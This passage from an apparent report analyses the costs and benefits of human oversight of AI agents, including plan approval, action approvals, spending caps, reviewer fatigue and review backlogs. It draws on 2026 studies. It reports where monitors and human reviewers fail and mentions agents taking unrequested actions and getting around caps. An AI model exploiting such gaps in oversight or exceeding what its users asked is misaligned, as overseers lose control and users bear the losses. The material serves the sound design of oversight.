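More than half of the cost is the value of good plans that the approver denies. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody sees what a cancelled survey would have found. Requesting a revision instead of denying the plan avoids most of the loss. If a wrongly rejected plan comes back for another ten-minute reading, the mistake costs $10 instead of $300, and the review is worth its cost once q exceeds about 0.12.

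The same reasoning helps interpret Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. If only 10% of plans were bad, users would be rejecting at least 29 good plans out of every 100. At $300 for each good plan lost, review would lose money even if users caught every bad one. So either much more than 10% of plans are bad, or many rejections lead to a revised plan.

Catching more bad plans is usually worth some extra reading. Raising the detection rate, q, from 0.6 to 0.7 is worth $9, or nine minutes of the approver's time. But at the 13.6% rate Anthropic's testers achieved with dangerous commands, the survey review would lose about $11 per plan.

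The approver may also weigh review time against losses differently from the company. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that shallow review is rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote to the reviewer. An approver who skims the plan in one minute saves nine minutes of their own time, while the company bears the $900 loss.

### Adding action approvals and a spending limit

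Suppose two other things can go wrong with the survey. B's worker may pay people who never finished the questionnaire (a 10% chance of losing $600), or the software may keep repeating payments from the company's account (a 2% chance of losing $3,000 beyond the plan). With no checks, the expected loss is $90 from bad plans and $60 from each of these faults, for a total of $210 per survey.

Approving payments in 40 batches of five respondents, at one minute per batch, costs $40. We assume these approvals prevent 60% of the losses from both payment faults but reveal nothing about the plan. A spending limit takes a minute to set and stops all the repeated payments.

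| Arrangement | Saved on bad plans | Saved on wrong payees | Saved on repeated payments | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | $54 | $0 | $0 | $23.50 | $30.50 |
| Forty action approvals | $0 | $36 | $36 | $40 | $32 |
| Spending limit | $0 | $0 | $60 | $1 | $59 |
| Plan approval and limit | $54 | $0 | $60 | $24.50 | $89.50 |
| All three | $54 | $36 | $60 | $64.50 | $85.50 |

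A gate that reserves budgets already includes the limit, but the table lists them separately to show what each contributes. The figures are not adjusted for the fact that a denied plan can't go wrong later. That adjustment would lower some of them by about a tenth.

Action approval does slightly better than plan approval when each is used alone. But with a spending limit in place, the forty action approvals cost $40 and save only another $36. This could easily change, since the approvals would save more than they cost if the chance of paying the wrong people rose above 11%, or if each approval took less than 54 seconds.

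The limit is the best single arrangement only if repeated payments are likely enough. If their chance were 0.5% instead of 2%, the limit would gain only $14 and plan approval would be the best single choice. A limit also doesn't prevent harm that comes from something other than spending. Suppose there is a 2% chance that B's worker emails the whole customer list and drives away business worth $5,000. A one-minute approval of that email, with the same 60% chance of catching the problem, would save $60 on average.

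This suggests combining plan approval and a limit with a few well-chosen action approvals. If B's worker paid respondents in four batches, approving each batch would cost $4. Even if these approvals prevented only 40% of the loss from wrong payees, they would add $20 and bring the total gain to $109.50.

Combining checks works best when they catch different faults. A second person reading every plan would save another $21.60 if their mistakes were independent of the first reader's, but would cost about $23 in time and wrongly denied plans. In practice, checks can overlap much more than this. In Anthropic's test, the AI classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that the human testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so adding the testers would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

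Plan approval and later checks probably overlap less. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of oversight with 48 participants in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but participants' ability to stop such actions once they were visible did not improve as much. The coding agent Devin already has checkpoints for both the plan and the finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

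### How many actions to review

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a formula for the average cost per action when an agent takes a share *a* of its actions without review:

T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

Here c_r is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread, β is 0, and the human should review every action when h is greater than c_r and none otherwise. If they do spread, the best share to leave unreviewed is:

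a* = (c_r/h − 1) / 2β

A result below 0 means reviewing every action, and a result above 1 means reviewing none. If a review costs $1, the expected harm is 30 cents and β is 1.5, the agent should take 78% of its actions alone. The formula is a conceptual model, not an estimate from data. It also treats all actions alike, although in the survey an early check is worth more than a late one, because a wrong list of respondents would spoil every later payment.

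The formula assumes that a review catches every error. The simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* drops that assumption and gives the reviewer of the ℓ-th request this chance of catching a problem:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer's catch rate is 100% through the 25th request, 70% at the 40th, and 20% from the 65th on. The average over forty approvals is 94%. If the reviewer instead approved all 200 payments one by one, the average would fall to 38%, and the cost, at a minute per approval, would rise from $40 to $200.

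In the simulation, a reviewer with the same capacity let through 57% of dangerous actions when the software sent every action for review, and 42% when it sent 64% of all actions. The shape of the fatigue curve is an assumption, and even a rested human reviewer makes mistakes.

### A direct comparison with people

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan measured the time people spent supervising an agent and their detection of overreach. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. One group reviewed every action, and another reviewed only the ten that an AI reviewer referred to them. A third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of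 four kinds of action.

| Arrangement | Requests per person | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 59.6% |
| AI review first | 10.0 | 120 s | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 129 s | 39.6% |

The rules did worst mainly because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask" and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This is weak evidence against a spending cap, because ordinary code enforces a cap without asking anyone. The AI reviewer correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to a human, who often approved them.

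People who approved every action took about eight seconds per action. At that speed, forty approvals would cost about $5 instead of $40, and adding them to plan approval and a limit would gain about $31 instead of losing $4. These people also denied about 6% of the actions the task required, so the illustrative values of 0.6 for q and 0.05 for f are close to what Yan measured for single actions.

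But forty similar payments would probably hold people's attention less well than 18 varied actions. Detection rates also varied widely by action, from 12% for an unrequested call to the airport to 79% for a public post. No real money was at stake, and Yan assigned some late recruits only to the group with standing rules, so the groups were not fully randomized.

### Waiting time and review load

The wait for approval can easily be a bigger drawback than the time spent reading. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in open-source projects during 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the median wait rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers wrote fewer comments. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this best, though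 they can't rule out that the code improved.

After subtracting $10 for reading, the survey review is worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than $30.50. That works out to about $7.80 an hour for a wait of 3.9 hours, or about $2.30 an hour for a wait of 13.5 hours. Delay can be a bigger problem with action approval, because the worker may have to wait each time. Forty waits of ten minutes add up to six hours and 40 minutes.

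When work waiting for review piles up, companies may review less of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that at one software company, proposed code changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The load per reviewer doubled, and the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Changes written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the skipped reviews would perhaps have caught little, but many defects never lead to a reversal.

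In a survey of 2,590 people, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 82% had used AI for review, but the results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more code. These results are correlations, and teams with the longest queues may be the most likely to adopt AI review.

How much review an agent needs also depends on how well the software identifies the work that should go to a human. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make 76% of results reliable, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At $10 per review, the first system's reviews would cost $960 more per 1,000 jobs.

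If review takes too much effort, people may switch it off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, sometimes because users had turned off the prompts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the queue exceeds it, slowing the work, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers. The company can check whether the limit is right by recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests.

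### What McKinsey's figure measures

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, a guide that quotes model prices from early July 2026, puts human oversight at 70–75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent, and tokens at 20–25%. An executive at the database company MongoDB cites the oversight figure in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times.

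The figure leaves out fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. McKinsey doesn't explain how it arrived at the numbers or how many banks they cover. It also says little about plan approval, because it describes oversight by risk and functional experts. For customer onboarding, a different banking process, McKinsey would expect such experts to review 10–20% of runs.

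Oversight can take up a large share of a job's cost without being excessive. A $10 review is about 1% of the total cost when the plan spends $900, but 77% when the job uses only $3 of tokens. Whether to review the $3 job depends on the harm it could do beyond wasting the $3. McKinsey estimates that agents could cut the cost of onboarding a customer from about $50–150 to $10–30, even with two to four teams providing oversight.

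### Limiting what is spent before results arrive

An approved budget can be gone before anyone knows whether the spending works. In *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*, Popov calls the money committed in the meantime the "proof gap". In his example, an advertising agent moves $1,000 an hour into a new mix of media and has committed $48,000 by the time the first useful sales figures arrive 48 hours later.

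Popov proposes a separate "risk budget", which is the most an agent may commit to an untested change before it produces the agreed evidence or gets new approval. With his example budget of $12,000, an agent spending $1,000 an hour would run out in 12 hours and then wait 36 hours for the figures, unless it cut its spending to $250 an hour.

He attaches three conditions:

- The parties agree beforehand what evidence counts, and the agent's own confidence does not.
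- The waiting period suits the goal, and late evidence leads to a pause instead of more money.
- The agent can't raise the cap or get around it by using a new channel or a second agent.

The first $150 of the survey's $600 budget could be released for 50 respondents, and the other $450 held until someone has checked their answers. If the check takes an hour and the worker pays one respondent every ten seconds, then without this hold the worker would spend all $600 before the check was finished. If there is a 10% chance that the answers are useless, and the check always detects this, holding back the $450 saves $45 on average, minus the cost of checking and waiting.

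A guarantee could also reduce the loss. If the survey panel refunded the full $600 for useless answers, the loss in that case would fall from $900 to $300. In the example, plan approval costs more than it saves when the loss is below $392. Popov argues that the buyer should keep the cap anyway, because a guarantee changes who bears the loss but doesn't show that the spending works. His article is a proposal and reports no trial.

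### The arrangements compared

The amounts and times in the table are for the survey example, and the payment speed is one respondent every ten seconds.

| Arrangement | When a human decides | Spending before review | Attention needed | Faults it can catch | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Once, before work starts | The planning allowance | About 10 minutes | Wrong goal, missing subtasks, poor value | Faults that appear during the work |
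| Action approval | Before each action | Whatever earlier actions cost | 40 minutes for 40 requests | Wrong payee, amount or terms | Poor value overall, violations built up over several steps |
| Standing limits | When setting the rules | Up to the limit | About a minute for a simple cap | Overspending, forbidden payees | Waste within the limit, harm beyond the money |
| Monitoring | During the work | $108 if stopping B takes six minutes | 33 minutes to watch all of B | Visible problems that develop slowly | Fast, silent or irreversible faults |
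| Review by another AI | Only if the AI passes on a request | Whatever earlier actions cost | Little, unless the AI often asks | Dangerous single actions | Poor value overall, attacks that mislead both AIs |
| Cap until results arrive | After the first results | $150 for the first 50 respondents | A few minutes to check the answers | Spending that produces poor results | Problems the first results don't show |
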